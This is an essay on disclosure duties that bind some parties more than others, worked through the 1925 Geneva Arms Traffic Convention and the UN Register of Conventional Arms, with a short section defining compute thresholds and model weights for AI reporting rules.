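# Disclosure duties that bind only some parties: arms registers, nuclear safeguards and AI reporting rules

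## What a one-sided disclosure duty is and how to recognise one

Arms-control agreements have long called for states to report some of what they buy, sell, own or build, and newer laws put similar duties on companies that develop artificial intelligence. These duties can fall more heavily on some parties than on others. Suppose two neighbouring states each add 100 tanks to their armies in the same year. One orders them from a foreign manufacturer, and the other gets them from its own factories. A register of international arms transfers will show 100 tanks for the importer and 0 for the other state, although both armies grew by the same amount.

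A disclosure duty is one-sided if, by its wording or in its effect, it exposes some parties' capabilities but leaves comparable capabilities of others unreported. A one-sided effect is harder to spot than one-sided wording because the text may treat everyone alike, and the difference appears only once the reports come in. States without arms industries complained of one-sidedness at the Geneva arms-trade conference of 1925. Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, found that some states still make this complaint about the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary annual register that centres on the arms trade.

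### The terms

A *producer* is a state or company that makes the controlled item itself, for its own use or for sale. A *buyer* obtains the item from someone else; a state that does so is also an importer. Many states are both producers and buyers. A *transfer* is the movement of an item from one party to another, which the seller reports as an export and the buyer as an import. *Holdings* are the total stock a party has on a given date, however it acquired them. *National production* means the items a state obtains from its own industry, which do not appear in trade returns because they do not cross a border.

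A *return* is the periodic report that a party files under the duty. Armenia's published return to the UN Register for 2010 is a short form that gives the name of the state, the calendar year and a table of imports by weapon category and exporting state. A line near the top reads "Background information provided: no". Background information includes holdings and national production, which each have their own column beside exports and imports in the UN's index of returns. States may leave those columns empty. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says that states "are requested" to report transfers and "may also" add background information.

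### What a trade register leaves blank

One line of bookkeeping connects these quantities:

holdings at year end = holdings at the start + imports + national production − exports − losses

Losses include scrapped, wrecked and destroyed equipment. If both neighbours start the year with 500 tanks and neither exports or loses any, the importer reaches 600 by buying 100 abroad, and the state with the factories reaches 600 by building 100. A trade register records imports and exports, but not opening stock, closing stock, national production or losses.

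Those blanks matter much less for a state with no arms factories. Everyone knows it produces no weapons, so its imports are its gross additions. An analyst who adds up the returns over a few decades can get close to the whole stock, with an error for losses and for whatever the state owned before the register began. This doesn't work for a producer, however many years the returns cover, because an outsider can't learn anything from its reported exports about the weapons it kept.

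The identity also gives a drafter a way round a state that will not report production. Rearranged, it reads:

national production − losses = change in holdings − imports + exports

A reader can therefore calculate a state's production minus its losses from two holdings returns a year apart and the trade returns for the same period. If a state declares 1,000 tanks in January and 1,060 in December, with no imports and 10 exports, its production minus its losses must be 60 + 10 = 70. It may have built 70 and lost none, or built 100 and scrapped 30. But the method fails where it would be most useful. If a state replaces 100 old tanks with 100 it has built itself, its holdings stay the same and the calculation gives zero.

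### The exposed share

How much of a state's rearmament a trade register can reveal depends on how the state arms itself. A simple ratio measures this:

exposed share = imports ÷ (imports + national production)

Béraud-Sudreau, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Arms-Production Capabilities in the Indo-Pacific Region*, give the figures needed to work it out. Writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), they estimated the major weapons that governments in the region acquired in 2016–20 and split them by origin. The figures are in millions of SIPRI's trend-indicator values, which measure the military worth of each weapon regardless of its price. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from their figures.

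| | Imports | of which made under licence | National production | Exposed share | Exposed share if licensed output goes unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1,735 | 49 | 35 | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Taiwan | 852 | 0 | 1,503 | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| China | 6,797 | 5,391 | 73,695 | 8.4% | 1.7% |

China imported almost four times as much as Thailand by this measure, so a trade register would show more Chinese acquisitions than Thai ones. But it would omit 73,695 units for China and only 35 for Thailand. Béraud-Sudreau and her colleagues concluded that monitoring arms flows remains useful mainly for states that still import a large part of what they acquire.

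The ratio is less precise than it looks. It measures arms by military worth, so one imported submarine can outweigh a large fleet of home-built armoured carriers and make a fairly self-reliant state look dependent. Because the Chinese production figure is a deliberately low estimate from patchy data, the true exposed share for those years was probably below 8.4%. The Diplomat (2025), a magazine on Asian affairs, described China as replacing imported weapons, especially Russian ones, with its own designs, so the share has probably fallen since. SIPRI's definition of major arms is also wider than the UN Register's, which has no category for the Russian air-defence systems China imported in the period.

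Licensed production causes the most trouble, so anyone drafting a duty has to decide how to treat it. Under a licence, a factory in the buyer's country builds or assembles a foreign design, often from imported kits. SIPRI counts the result as an import, but governments often do not. India acquired about 252 Su-30MKI combat aircraft, a Russian design, between 2002 and 2018. Wezeman and colleagues found that India had reported importing 72 and Russia had reported exporting 52. Most of the aircraft were assembled at least partly in India, which is probably why the two governments left them out. On SIPRI's count, imports made up 84% of all India's acquisitions in 2016–20, but 58 of those 84 percentage points were licensed production. If nobody reports that production, the share visible in a trade register drops to about 26%. A buyer can therefore keep most of its acquisitions out of a trade register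 by assembling foreign designs at home.

### Four ways a duty becomes one-sided

A drafter can test a duty by imagining that each party makes the same gain in capability, by the route it would actually use, and checking what each would have to report. Calling a duty "non-discriminatory" does not show that it would pass. In 1991 the UN General Assembly asked for a "universal and non-discriminatory" register of arms transfers, to which states could add information on holdings and production. A rival amendment, in the UN General Assembly's *General and Complete Disarmament* (1991), also used "non-discriminatory", but for a register that would have included production and stockpiles from the start.

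A disclosure duty is most plainly one-sided when the text gives different parties different duties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards on their nuclear material, but does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises. The difference is clear from the wording, and the argument is over whether it is justified.

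A text can also place the same duty on every party but affect them unequally, because they acquire the item in different ways. The two neighbours with their tanks are one example, and the UN Register is another. Thailand and China receive the same request to report transfers, but a full answer covers nearly everything Thailand acquires and about a twelfth of what China acquires. The exposed share is the right tool for recognising such cases, because the wording doesn't show the unequal effect.

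Thresholds and exemptions can make a disclosure duty one-sided even when it appears to cover everyone. In the Register's early years, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, states reported warships from 750 tonnes upwards, artillery from 100 mm calibre and missiles from a range of 25 km. Under such a tonnage limit, a state with 800-tonne corvettes would have to report them, while a rival with 700-tonne boats would not. Every duty needs some lower limit, so the test is whether the parties' forces cluster on opposite sides of it.

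A disclosure duty can also be one-sided because a party refuses to join, even if the text treats all parties equally. The Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions requires its members to notify one another of major weapons they acquire, whether imported or produced domestically. The United States, by far the largest military spender in the Americas, signed the convention but never ratified it, so the duty does not bind it.

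Refusing to report hides much more about a state that makes its own arms than about one that buys them, because a buyer's imports still appear in its suppliers' reports. Algeria, Nigeria and Sudan have very limited arms industries, and as of 2020 none of them had ever reported to the UN Register, yet Wezeman and colleagues could trace some of their purchases this way. Iran last reported for 1998. It has since built up its own arms industry, especially missiles, and UN sanctions from 2010 barred it from importing any of the weapons the Register covers, so outsiders could learn nothing from suppliers' reports.

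However, a state that leaves information out of its UN return may still publish it elsewhere. The United States gives the UN only total figures for its own production, but its public budget documents list exactly how many major weapons the government has requested money for. China reports neither holdings nor production to the UN and publishes no regular, comprehensive documents that would fill the gap. The missing data therefore conceal little about American weapons and a good deal about Chinese ones. To judge a disclosure duty, one has to ask what the parties would learn about each other without it.

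### Reading a return

A return is *correct* if what the party declared is true, and *complete* if the party declared everything it should have. A return that lists 100 imported tanks when only 80 arrived is incorrect. Russia's return for 2018 was incomplete. Open sources confirm that Russia delivered two submarines to Algeria that year, but Wezeman and colleagues did not find them in the return. Completeness is much harder to establish than correctness, because an inspector can go and look at a declared item but first has to find an undeclared one. Both are separate from whether the duty is one-sided, since a state can file a correct and complete return under a duty that does not cover its factories.

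Returns also differ in who may read them. The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) exchange information every year on part of their holdings and on the major weapons they procure, but they don't publish it. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its members to report imports and exports but lets each state choose whether to make its return public. Nine of the 62 returns for 2018 were open only to other members. This choice affects how one-sided a duty is in practice. In a closed exchange, a state shows its figures only to states that must show it theirs. A public register is open to everyone, including governments that have never filed a return, so a state that reports its arms purchases may gain general trust but also reveal them to a rival that stayed out.

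A duty to report what a party holds differs from a limit on what it may hold. A state that only has to report its tanks can report 100 new ones and order 100 more the next day. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, by contrast, set ceilings on tanks and other heavy weapons, and its members exchanged figures so that they could check one another against the ceilings. Either kind of rule can be uneven even where the other is not. A state may also be willing to publish its stock but not to cap it, or the reverse, so an objection to one kind of rule is not necessarily an objection to the other.

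### The terms for AI

The AI rules in later sections count different objects. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, the *model weights*. A *training run* is the computation that sets those numbers from data, and whoever has a copy of the finished weights can run the model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*, short for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The press often confuses this with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. A *compute threshold* is an amount of FLOP above which a training run or a model falls under a rule. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The run comes to roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would fall under a rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ but not one with a threshold of 10²⁶.

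Much of the older vocabulary also applies to AI. A company that trains a model for itself is a producer, and one that obtains the weights from another company is a buyer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which studies computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips running for several months, describes two checks much like those for correctness and completeness: inspectors would have to confirm that declared uses of the chips are what their owners claim, and that there are no undeclared uses. For weights, the exports term drops out of the bookkeeping identity, because a company that sends its weights abroad still has them, whereas a state that exports a tank has one fewer. A single training run can therefore add to the holdings of any number of parties.

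## Choosing who must report: the Arms Traffic Convention of 1925

In May and June 1925, delegations from 44 states met at Geneva to write a treaty on the international arms trade. The League of Nations had convened them to replace a failed convention of 1919. Many of these states bought their weapons from others at the conference. The draft treaty would make their purchases public, while states with arms factories could go on equipping their own armies unobserved. The buyers complained about this in the opening debates, and the United States proposed a remedy, but the treaty completed on 17 June still covered purchases and left out production.

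### The convention of 1919

The First World War left large stocks of weapons in many parts of the world, and in September 1919 the victorious powers and their allies tried to stop these weapons from spreading. At Saint-Germain-en-Laye, near Paris, 23 states, including the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, agreed to ban exports of artillery, machine-guns, military rifles and similar weapons (HM Stationery Office, *Convention for the Control of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition*, 1919). A party could license exceptions, but only for its own government or the government of another party. The convention therefore barred parties from selling these weapons to states that had not joined.

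Each party also had to publish a yearly report of the export licences it had granted, with quantities and destinations. This duty fell on exporters, but the information was largely about their customers and left out arms that a state made for itself.

The earlier convention failed because the United States refused to ratify it. Viscount Cecil, a British minister who had attended the meeting that drew up the new draft, explained why this mattered in the House of Lords on 14 May 1925. He said it was no use for four out of five producing countries to make such an arrangement if the fifth was free to do as it liked (Hansard 1925, the record of the British Parliament). At Geneva the Chinese delegate put the number of ratifications at eleven. American intentions were still uncertain when work on a replacement began. Under instructions from 1924, published by the Office of the Historian at the US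 State Department, the American representative was not to give the impression that a new convention would necessarily go to the Senate.

The League's Temporary Mixed Commission, which studied disarmament questions, kept two measures from 1919 in its new draft. Governments would license exports of purely military arms, which only governments could buy, and the parties would publish returns of their trade. Cecil called publicity the main purpose. He accepted that governments could buy arms where they liked, but he thought the world would gain from knowing what was happening in the trade.

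### What the buyers objected to

The Greek delegate objected to both licences and publicity, according to the verbatim record in Qatar Digital Library's *File 1355/1917 Pt 6 'Arms Traffic Convention'* (1925), a volume of British India Office papers. He argued that licences would give the great producers joint control over everyone else's supply, and that a small state would have to accept whatever economic or political conditions they attached. Publicity, he said, would reveal the defence secrets of the smaller non-producing states, while the great producers could keep "the most absolute secrecy". He objected that the convention was based on inequality, although the League was based on the equality of its members.

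He also predicted that small states would start making arms themselves to escape the pressure and the one-sided publicity, so factories would multiply and armaments would grow. Only later procurement records could test this prediction. He said Greece would sign a convention based on equality, but he was convinced that the conference would never unanimously accept one that tended to disarm the non-producing countries before settling the questions of security and general disarmament.

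A drafter needs to treat the complaints about supply and secrecy separately because they have different remedies. A producer that published its entire output could still refuse to sell to Greece, and a treaty could guarantee Greece's right to buy but require every purchase to be published. The conference partly met the complaint about supply. The buying states disliked having to apply to a foreign government for permission to buy. Under the solution described in the report by India's delegates, in Qatar Digital Library's *League of Nations, Conference for the Supervision of the International Trade* (1925), the arms firm or its agent would apply for the licence and present a written order from the buying government. This spared the buyers some humiliation but did not keep their purchases private.

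Sweden's delegate, Hennings, objected only to publicity. Sweden already had a fairly strict licence system and did not oppose making such a system general. According to the verbatim record, he said publicity would have "a very unequal effect", because countries without an arms industry would see all their imports published, however necessary to their security, while the great producers could obtain what they needed without the public hearing of it.

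Hennings then made a point that the Greek delegate had not. Some countries need an arms industry for their defence, but their own forces buy too little in peacetime to keep it going, so it depends on exports. Publicity would expose these countries much more than a producer with a large home market. The exposed share, which divides a state's imports by everything it acquires, does not register this problem. A second ratio does:

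exposed output = exports ÷ total output of the state's arms factories

Suppose a small state makes 100 guns in a year, sells 80 abroad and keeps 20, while a great power makes 1,000, sells 50 and keeps 950. Trade returns would reveal 80% of the small state's output and 5% of the great power's. A rival could also use the small state's return to estimate how many guns its factories could supply to its army if war stopped the exports. Hennings thought it might have been better to deal with publicity about armaments as a whole.

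On 7 May the Greek delegation put its complaint into a draft resolution that would have made equal treatment of producing and non-producing countries the basis of the convention. Lord Onslow, the British delegate, described what followed in a telegram to London the next day. The president of the conference, Count Carton de Wiart, wanted to postpone the discussion. El Salvador's delegate objected, and the Brazilian delegate proposed debating the resolution at once and voting later. Onslow opposed even a debate because many delegates had no instructions. Most of his colleagues agreed, and the president promised to try to persuade the Greeks to wait.

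Some delegates criticised the president for sending questions to the smaller committees without enough direction on principles. India's delegates thought he had been wise, given the mass of conflicting amendments. But the order of business mattered a good deal to the buyers, because it is late to ask whether a return should cover trade alone once a committee is working out the columns of a trade return.

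### The producers' answer and the American offer

The producers replied that they had come to Geneva to regulate trade. Italy's delegate, Chimienti, said in the opening debates that publicity was not control of production, and that the convention would keep watch on the arms trade without interfering in how manufacturers ran their business. Cecil likewise told the Lords that the draft was a convention for traffic in arms, "and not for anything else at present". Onslow urged the conference to keep the draft's publicity clauses. The conference's General Committee unanimously accepted the principle of publicity and left the details to a committee on customs.

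Whether this answer is good enough depends on who reads the returns. Cecil was right about the public, which learns more from trade figures than from no figures at all. But a state that buys its weapons abroad, and whose neighbour makes its own, will reveal information about its forces to that neighbour and learn nothing comparable in return. The unanimous vote suggests that the buyers could accept publicity itself and objected to its scope.

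League members had already promised something broader. Lord Parmoor, who had dealt with the subject at Geneva, reminded the Lords that Article 8 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, committed members to exchange "full and frank information" about the scale of their armaments and about industries they could turn to war. That commitment covered producers as well as buyers. Cecil replied that the arms-trade question had not arisen under Article 8. He said the League was carrying out that article through an annual book compiled from what governments had already published. Such a book could not reveal anything a government had chosen to keep secret.

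Theodore Burton, the American delegate, proposed to remove the inequality. According to a Times report that Parmoor read out in the Lords, Burton said the United States was willing to join a convention compelling arms-producing states to publish their production statistics. Cecil understood this to include what producers made for their own use, "so that everybody will be on equal terms". The convention would have disclosed national production, which trade returns omit, and the United States would have had to publish its own figures. Parmoor asked whether Britain had accepted. Cecil did not know, and promised only that the government would consider the proposal with great sympathy.

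The publication duties in the final treaty do not cover arms production. The buyers got only a phrase at the start of Article 6, which introduces the trade returns as a preliminary to "a general system of publicity for armaments irrespective of their origin". The phrase set no date for this system and required nobody to report anything.

The work on production moved to a separate convention. The India Office papers list a declaration on the manufacture of arms, dated 8 June 1925. By June 1927 a special commission of the League had prepared draft texts on private manufacture, a minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1927). A duty on private firms alone would have been one-sided again, because a state could still arm itself from government arsenals. The Evening Post's *Qualified Support* (1927) reported that Washington favoured publishing statistics from both private and government factories but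 would not agree to international control of arms made in the United States. The convention on manufacture was still a draft in a later report to the League's Assembly, which the National Library of New Zealand holds. In 1934 the United States sponsored a treaty covering both manufacture and trade, but those talks ran into a dispute over inspecting factories.

### What the treaty required for each kind of weapon

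Part of the argument at Geneva was over which weapons to cover. Britain, a leading naval power, proposed removing warships and aircraft from the draft. It argued that the construction and ownership of warships were already public, so a licence system would add only the inconvenience of searches in transit, and that nobody could satisfactorily distinguish military aircraft from civil ones. Cecil read these reasons to the Lords. Parmoor thought it invidious for Britain to ask for an exception for naval equipment, where its own interest was greatest. A technical committee adopted the British amendment by a narrow majority after three days of discussion.

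The French pressed for including aeroplanes. Britain argued that military and civil aircraft were too alike to legislate for separately, and India's delegates noted that the French government was making the same argument in concurrent talks about an arms embargo on China. The conference left both warships and aircraft in the treaty but applied lighter duties to them. The table sets out the rules for ordinary trade, outside the special zones in Africa and Asia where stricter ones applied.

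| Weapons | Needed for export | What governments had to publish | What stayed unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I: arms designed only for war | Licence or approved export declaration, with a written order from the buying government | Imports and exports each quarter, by country | Arms made at home for home use |
| Category II: arms with both military and civilian uses | Licence or export declaration; the rules for Category I if a shipment seemed meant for war | Imports and exports each quarter, by country | Arms made at home for home use |
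| Category III: warships | No licence if the ship moved under its own power or under tow | Each ship built for, or transferred to, another government | Ships built at home for the home navy |
| Category IV: aircraft and their engines | Nothing | Exports each quarter, by destination | Aircraft made at home for home use |
| Category V: other arms | Nothing | Nothing | All trade and production |

For the first two categories, the returns had to show the value of the arms and their weight or number, and had to be published within two months of the end of each quarter. This went further than the 1919 convention, because exporters would report four times a year instead of once and importers would also have to publish returns. Readers could then compare what one state claimed to have sent with what another claimed to have received. The burden of making this comparison possible fell on buyers, who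 now had to report purchases that their suppliers were already reporting.

The rules for warships show the one-sidedness most clearly. Article 7 required a state to report three times on every warship its yards built for a foreign government: at the signing of the contract, at the laying of the keel, and on delivery. The first two reports gave the ship's displacement, length, beam and draught. The last added the number and calibre of its guns, its torpedo tubes, bomb-throwers and machine-guns, in a statement signed by the shipbuilder and countersigned by an officer of the buying state. If Greece ordered a destroyer from a British yard, the world would learn its size within months of the contract, but the same yard could build an identical ship for the Royal Navy without any report. If Britain was right that warship construction was public knowledge anyway, this difference did little harm,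 but the reports on foreign orders also added little.

Only exporters had to report aircraft, and they had six months to do so. Buyers published no returns for aircraft, so the exporters' returns could not be matched against them. But the exporters' returns named the destinations, so buyers' purchases still became public.

Other articles determined who could avoid the duty to report. Article 11 required parties to apply the same conditions of authorisation, and as far as possible of publicity, to imports from states outside the convention, so a buyer could not avoid its own reporting duty by choosing an outside supplier. Article 32 exempted arms that a party sent from its own territory to its own forces anywhere, so a power with overseas garrisons could ship them rifles without reporting it. Article 33 suspended the rules on supervision and publicity for shipments to a state at war until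 peace returned. In peacetime, therefore, the only dependable way for a state to acquire heavy weapons unreported was to make them itself. The Greek delegate had warned that small states would do this.

### The exemption for Russia's neighbours

Soviet Russia declined to attend the conference, which made the problem worse for the countries on its border. In the first week, the Romanian delegate told Onslow that his government was seriously concerned that the convention would make public the arms purchases of Russia's small neighbours while Russia kept the advantage of secrecy. Romania then moved an amendment. By 2 June the conference had excused Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Poland and Romania from periodic returns of their arms imports until Russia joined, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Arms Conference* (1925).

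Burton asked scathingly whether the League's protection was a mere scrap of paper, since these nations were afraid to trust in it. Onslow agreed with him and said that Britain wanted a workable convention. Yet the British delegate had supported the amendment, according to a minister's statement to the Commons on 17 June, recorded in Hansard. Britain had also proposed removing Russia from the list of states whose adherence was needed for the convention to come into force, because waiting for an absent state would have delayed it indefinitely. With both changes, the treaty could start without Russia, and the states most afraid of Russia would not have to report in the meantime.

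The exemption's drafting had a weakness that its critics at Geneva did not mention. It was to end when Russia joined the convention, but joining would have obliged Russia to publish only its arms trade. The five neighbours would then have had to disclose their imports while Russia could still keep its arms production secret. An exemption that lasted until Russia published its production would have matched Romania's complaint better.

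Such an exemption also has to cover what suppliers report. Article 6 required exporters to break down their sales by destination, so exempting Poland would achieve little if France's own return listed 200 guns for Poland. The choice of exempt states was also open to challenge, because Turkey, Persia and China bordered Russia too but were not among the five. A test that any state could apply to itself, such as having a land border with a producer that files no returns, would have been easier to defend than a list of names.

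### Ratification

Eighteen of the 44 delegations signed the convention immediately. According to India's delegates, the signatories included five of the Great Powers and the principal arms-producing countries except Belgium and Czechoslovakia. The Belgians explained that their government had just fallen and they did not want to commit its successor. Turkey's delegate, Tewfik Bey, refused to sign because he thought the convention went much too far in limiting non-producing governments' power to acquire the arms they wanted. India's delegates also found some colleagues cynical about whether the work would achieve anything.

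By 1930 nine governments had ratified: Britain, China, Egypt, France, Liberia, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Venezuela. But Hansard records a minister telling the Commons that Britain's ratification depended on nine other states ratifying too: Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Poland used an exemption that the conference had allowed Russia's neighbours. Its reservation suspended Articles 6 and 9, which freed it from export returns, including those for aircraft, and from import returns.

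Hansard (1931) adds Denmark, Sweden and Australia to the list. It lists all three, along with Britain and France, as having attached a reservation, although the 1930 answer had called the French ratification unconditional. Only two of the nine states that Britain named, Spain and Sweden, had ratified, and the convention never entered into force.

A condition like Britain's protects a producer from being bound while its competitors are free, but it gives a veto to the least willing state on the list. If each of nine states independently has a 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all nine ratify is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 13%. In practice the chances are linked, since each government watches the others, and a reluctant one can point to another that has not ratified.

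### How far one-sidedness caused the failure

One-sided disclosure does not seem to have been the main cause of the treaty's failure. We would then expect producers to have joined and buyers to have stayed out, a pattern that somewhat fits the signatures at Geneva but not the ratifications. China, Egypt, Liberia and Venezuela, none of them a leading arms producer, ratified without conditions, while Italy, Japan, Belgium, Czechoslovakia and the United States were missing from the 1931 list of ratifications. Sweden, whose delegate had carefully stated the case against unequal publicity, ratified with a reservation. Greece, Turkey and Romania were not on the list, so the complaint may well have decided the matter for the states that pressed it hardest. But they were not among the states whose ratification Britain required, so they could not block the treaty through that condition.

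The producers' reluctance to move without one another is the better explanation. It had already defeated the 1919 convention, as Cecil said, and Britain's condition for ratifying the 1925 convention reflected it. The one-sided reporting duty probably made producers more reluctant. Because exporters had to name their customers' governments, a buyer that wanted secrecy had a reason to prefer a supplier outside the convention, at least if the buyer was outside it too. A producer that joined alone therefore risked losing orders. This is an inference from how the returns worked, and the parliamentary answers do not give Britain's reasons.

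Some historians would look for the cause in the League itself. Maiolo and Robson (2025), in *The League of Nations*, argue that its main purpose was to give its leading powers, including the United States, control over the world's resources, weapons and populations, and that it presented this as neutral technical work. Much in the two conventions fits this argument. The 1919 text barred arms licences for any country that refused the "tutelage" under which it had been placed, and both conventions set stricter rules for large parts of Africa and Asia. In March 1925 British officials discussed dropping the word "prohibited" for these areas to induce Turkey and Persia to join, but Persia's delegation still walked out.

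Maiolo and Robson's view helps to explain why buyers distrusted the convention. It explains less well why several great powers did not ratify it, since they should have been attracted to the treaty if it served them so well. Burton's offer does not fit easily with this view either, because it would have opened the producers' own factories to public view.

There is also little sign that an equal duty would have fared better. The natural place for one was the separate convention on manufacture, which remained a draft. The Geneva conference produced one lasting agreement, the protocol against gas and bacteriological warfare, which the subtitle of *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2018) calls the League's only arms control agreement. It banned every party from using these weapons but did not require anyone to disclose what they held, so producers could accept it without opening their factories or their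 books.

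## Choosing what must be reported: the UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991 and handled the old dispute over production much as the Geneva conference had in 1925. States would report their arms trade at once, and the Assembly would decide about production later. This time the Assembly set dates for revisiting the question, and expert groups have returned to it every few years. By 2022 reporting production was still optional, and most states had stopped reporting even their trade.

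### What states report

Resolution 46/36 L passed with 150 votes in favour, none against and two abstentions. Its text, reprinted in an information booklet by the United Nations (2001), "calls upon" all member states to report their arms imports and exports every year. Until the Register expands, it only "invites" them to add "available background information" on their holdings, national production and policies. Neither request is legally binding, but "calls upon" is the stronger wording, so a state that leaves out its imports disregards the resolution more than one that leaves out its production.

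The word "available" weakens the invitation further. According to the booklet, states don't need to prepare anything special. They can send existing government documents in any form they like, and can ask the UN not to publish the figures.

The trade figures cover seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Each line of a return gives a category, the other state and a number of items. States need not name the model, which matters most for missiles. In the booklet's example, a state that exports 6 launchers and 500 missiles may report 506 items, which a reader could not distinguish from 500 launchers and 6 missiles.

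A panel of technical experts adjusted the categories in 1992, before states submitted their first reports. It lowered the general threshold for warships from 850 tonnes to 750 and added smaller vessels that carry missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 km. A 400-tonne attack craft therefore counts if it carries such missiles, but not if it has only guns. This is a good way to fix a threshold because it considers what a ship can do as well as its weight.

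### Why the Assembly postponed production

The resolution gives no reason for the delay, but its history suggests one. In 1988 the Assembly had commissioned an expert study of international arms transfers, which recommended a transfer register. According to *Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997), the Gulf War then showed what uncontrolled transfers could lead to. Governments had therefore prepared a case for reporting transfers, but had not yet worked out how to report holdings and production. The resolution gave that job to the 1992 panel. The European Union and Japan pushed for the Register and had to overcome some suspicion in the United States, the state that had offered in 1925 to publish its production.

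On a short timetable, the panel was to report in 1992, governments were to send their views by April 1994, and another group was then to prepare a decision for the Assembly. The panel reported on ways to expand the Register, but the Assembly left reporting on holdings and production voluntary. The 1994 group discussed expansion at length but agreed on none of the proposals.

In 1997 experts from 25 countries again failed to agree on how the Register should treat arms holdings and production, but they recommended that the UN publish the background information alongside the trade figures. According to Chalmers and Greene's *The UN Register of Conventional Arms* (1999), the UN had until then kept this information in a filing cabinet at its New York headquarters, although researchers at Bradford University had been republishing it.

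The 2000 group considered a proposal to work towards including production, which would have made the Register more balanced. In the end, it welcomed the reports some states already made voluntarily. Its chairman, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, told the Assembly's disarmament committee that any substantial change depended on the political and security climate.

Later groups made other changes, such as bringing in small arms and allowing a state with no trade to file one "nil" return covering up to three years. They changed little on production, according to UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), written at the UN's disarmament research institute by two consultants to that year's expert group. Every group since 1994 had considered giving production a higher status, but the only change any of them recommended was the 2022 group's reference form for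 states that choose to report it. A common form makes the figures easier to compare but gives a reluctant state no new reason to send them.

### The Arab League's objections

The members of the Arab League refused for years to take part in a register with this scope. In an October 2002 statement (United Nations, 2002), they supported transparency in principle but said it had to be balanced, comprehensive and non-discriminatory. They regretted that the 2000 group had failed to add holdings, national production and weapons of mass destruction, above all nuclear weapons, to the register. They argued that the Middle East was a special case because Israel possessed nuclear weapons and was the only state in the region outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

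In October 2001, Syria's delegate said that Israel could make all sorts of sophisticated weapons for itself, and that the transparency it claimed therefore covered only a small part of its arsenal (United Nations, 2001, meeting record). He therefore abstained on the annual resolution supporting the Register. By November 2005 the Arab League's tone had hardened. Egypt's delegate, speaking for the League, said that the Register had no reason to exist in its current form, according to the UN press summary *Transparency in Arms, Preserving Antarctica, Disarmament Commission Work Programme Addressed*.

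The League also argued that the failure to expand the Register was incompatible with the resolution that founded it. This is a fair reading for holdings and production, because the resolution included the phrase "early expansion" and named both. The argument is much weaker for nuclear weapons, because the resolution referred that subject to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva, and asked it to find practical ways to make such weapons more transparent.

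Most governments replied that adding nuclear weapons would wreck the Register. Some opposed any nuclear register on principle, and others feared that adding them would stall the existing one. The 1997 review gave them some evidence. Early on, the experts seemed close to lowering three thresholds: artillery from 100 mm to 75 mm, warships from 750 tonnes to 400, and missile range from 25 km to 10. Egypt then refused to agree unless the Register also covered weapons of mass destruction. South Africa and others also insisted on including light weapons, and the changes failed. Chalmers and Greene pointed out that Egypt had not filed a return since the Register's first year.

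But the reply addresses only part of the complaint. A group could add the production of tanks and aircraft to the Register without touching nuclear weapons or revealing nuclear secrets. The nuclear question was also not the only obstacle. The 2000 group agreed to leave that question to the General Assembly, but still could not agree on any change to the seven categories. These groups worked by consensus, so any member could hold up even a modest change.

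Despite the League's boycott, suppliers' returns filed in 1997 disclosed transfers of 484 battle tanks, 1,463 armoured combat vehicles and 28 combat aircraft to the Middle East and North Africa. The boycott therefore concealed relatively little, which made it an easy form of protest. Not all the League's members kept it up. In 1998 Jordan and Qatar reported imports, and seven Arab states voted for the resolution supporting the Register, as Chalmers and Greene noted the following year.

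### How many states report

The table shows how many states reported for selected years. The last column matters because states keep filing late returns. The count for 1992, for instance, rose from 82 states in November 1993 to 93 by August 2000.

| Year of the transfers | States reporting | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 82 | November 1993 |
| 1997 | 95 | November 1998 |
| 2001 | 124 | June 2020 |
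| 2013 | 61 | June 2020 |
| 2017 | 52 | June 2020 |
| 2018 | 36 | June 2020 |
| 2021 | 40 | August 2022 |

The counts dated June 2020 come from *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls* (Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar, 2020), a SIPRI study that included only returns found online. The UN's own totals are higher, with 60 states counted for 2017, perhaps because some had filed nil returns that covered several years. These higher totals probably explain why UNIDIR could say that 40 returns would be the lowest level in the Register's history if no more arrived, although the SIPRI study had counted only 36 for 2018.

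Far fewer states report production. Between 1992 and 1998, 47 governments reported their holdings at least once and 29 reported their national production. Of the 40 states that had submitted reports for 2021 by the end of August 2022, only four included production.

### Why states stopped reporting

The Register's unequal scope helps to explain why most Arab states stayed out from the start. It cannot by itself explain the later fall in participation, because the scope was just as unequal while participation was climbing to 124 states. The returns for 2017 do, however, fit the pattern expected if the scope had driven states away, with arms importers leaving and exporters staying. Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, found that nine of the ten largest exporters of the previous five years had reported, but only three of the ten largest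 importers.

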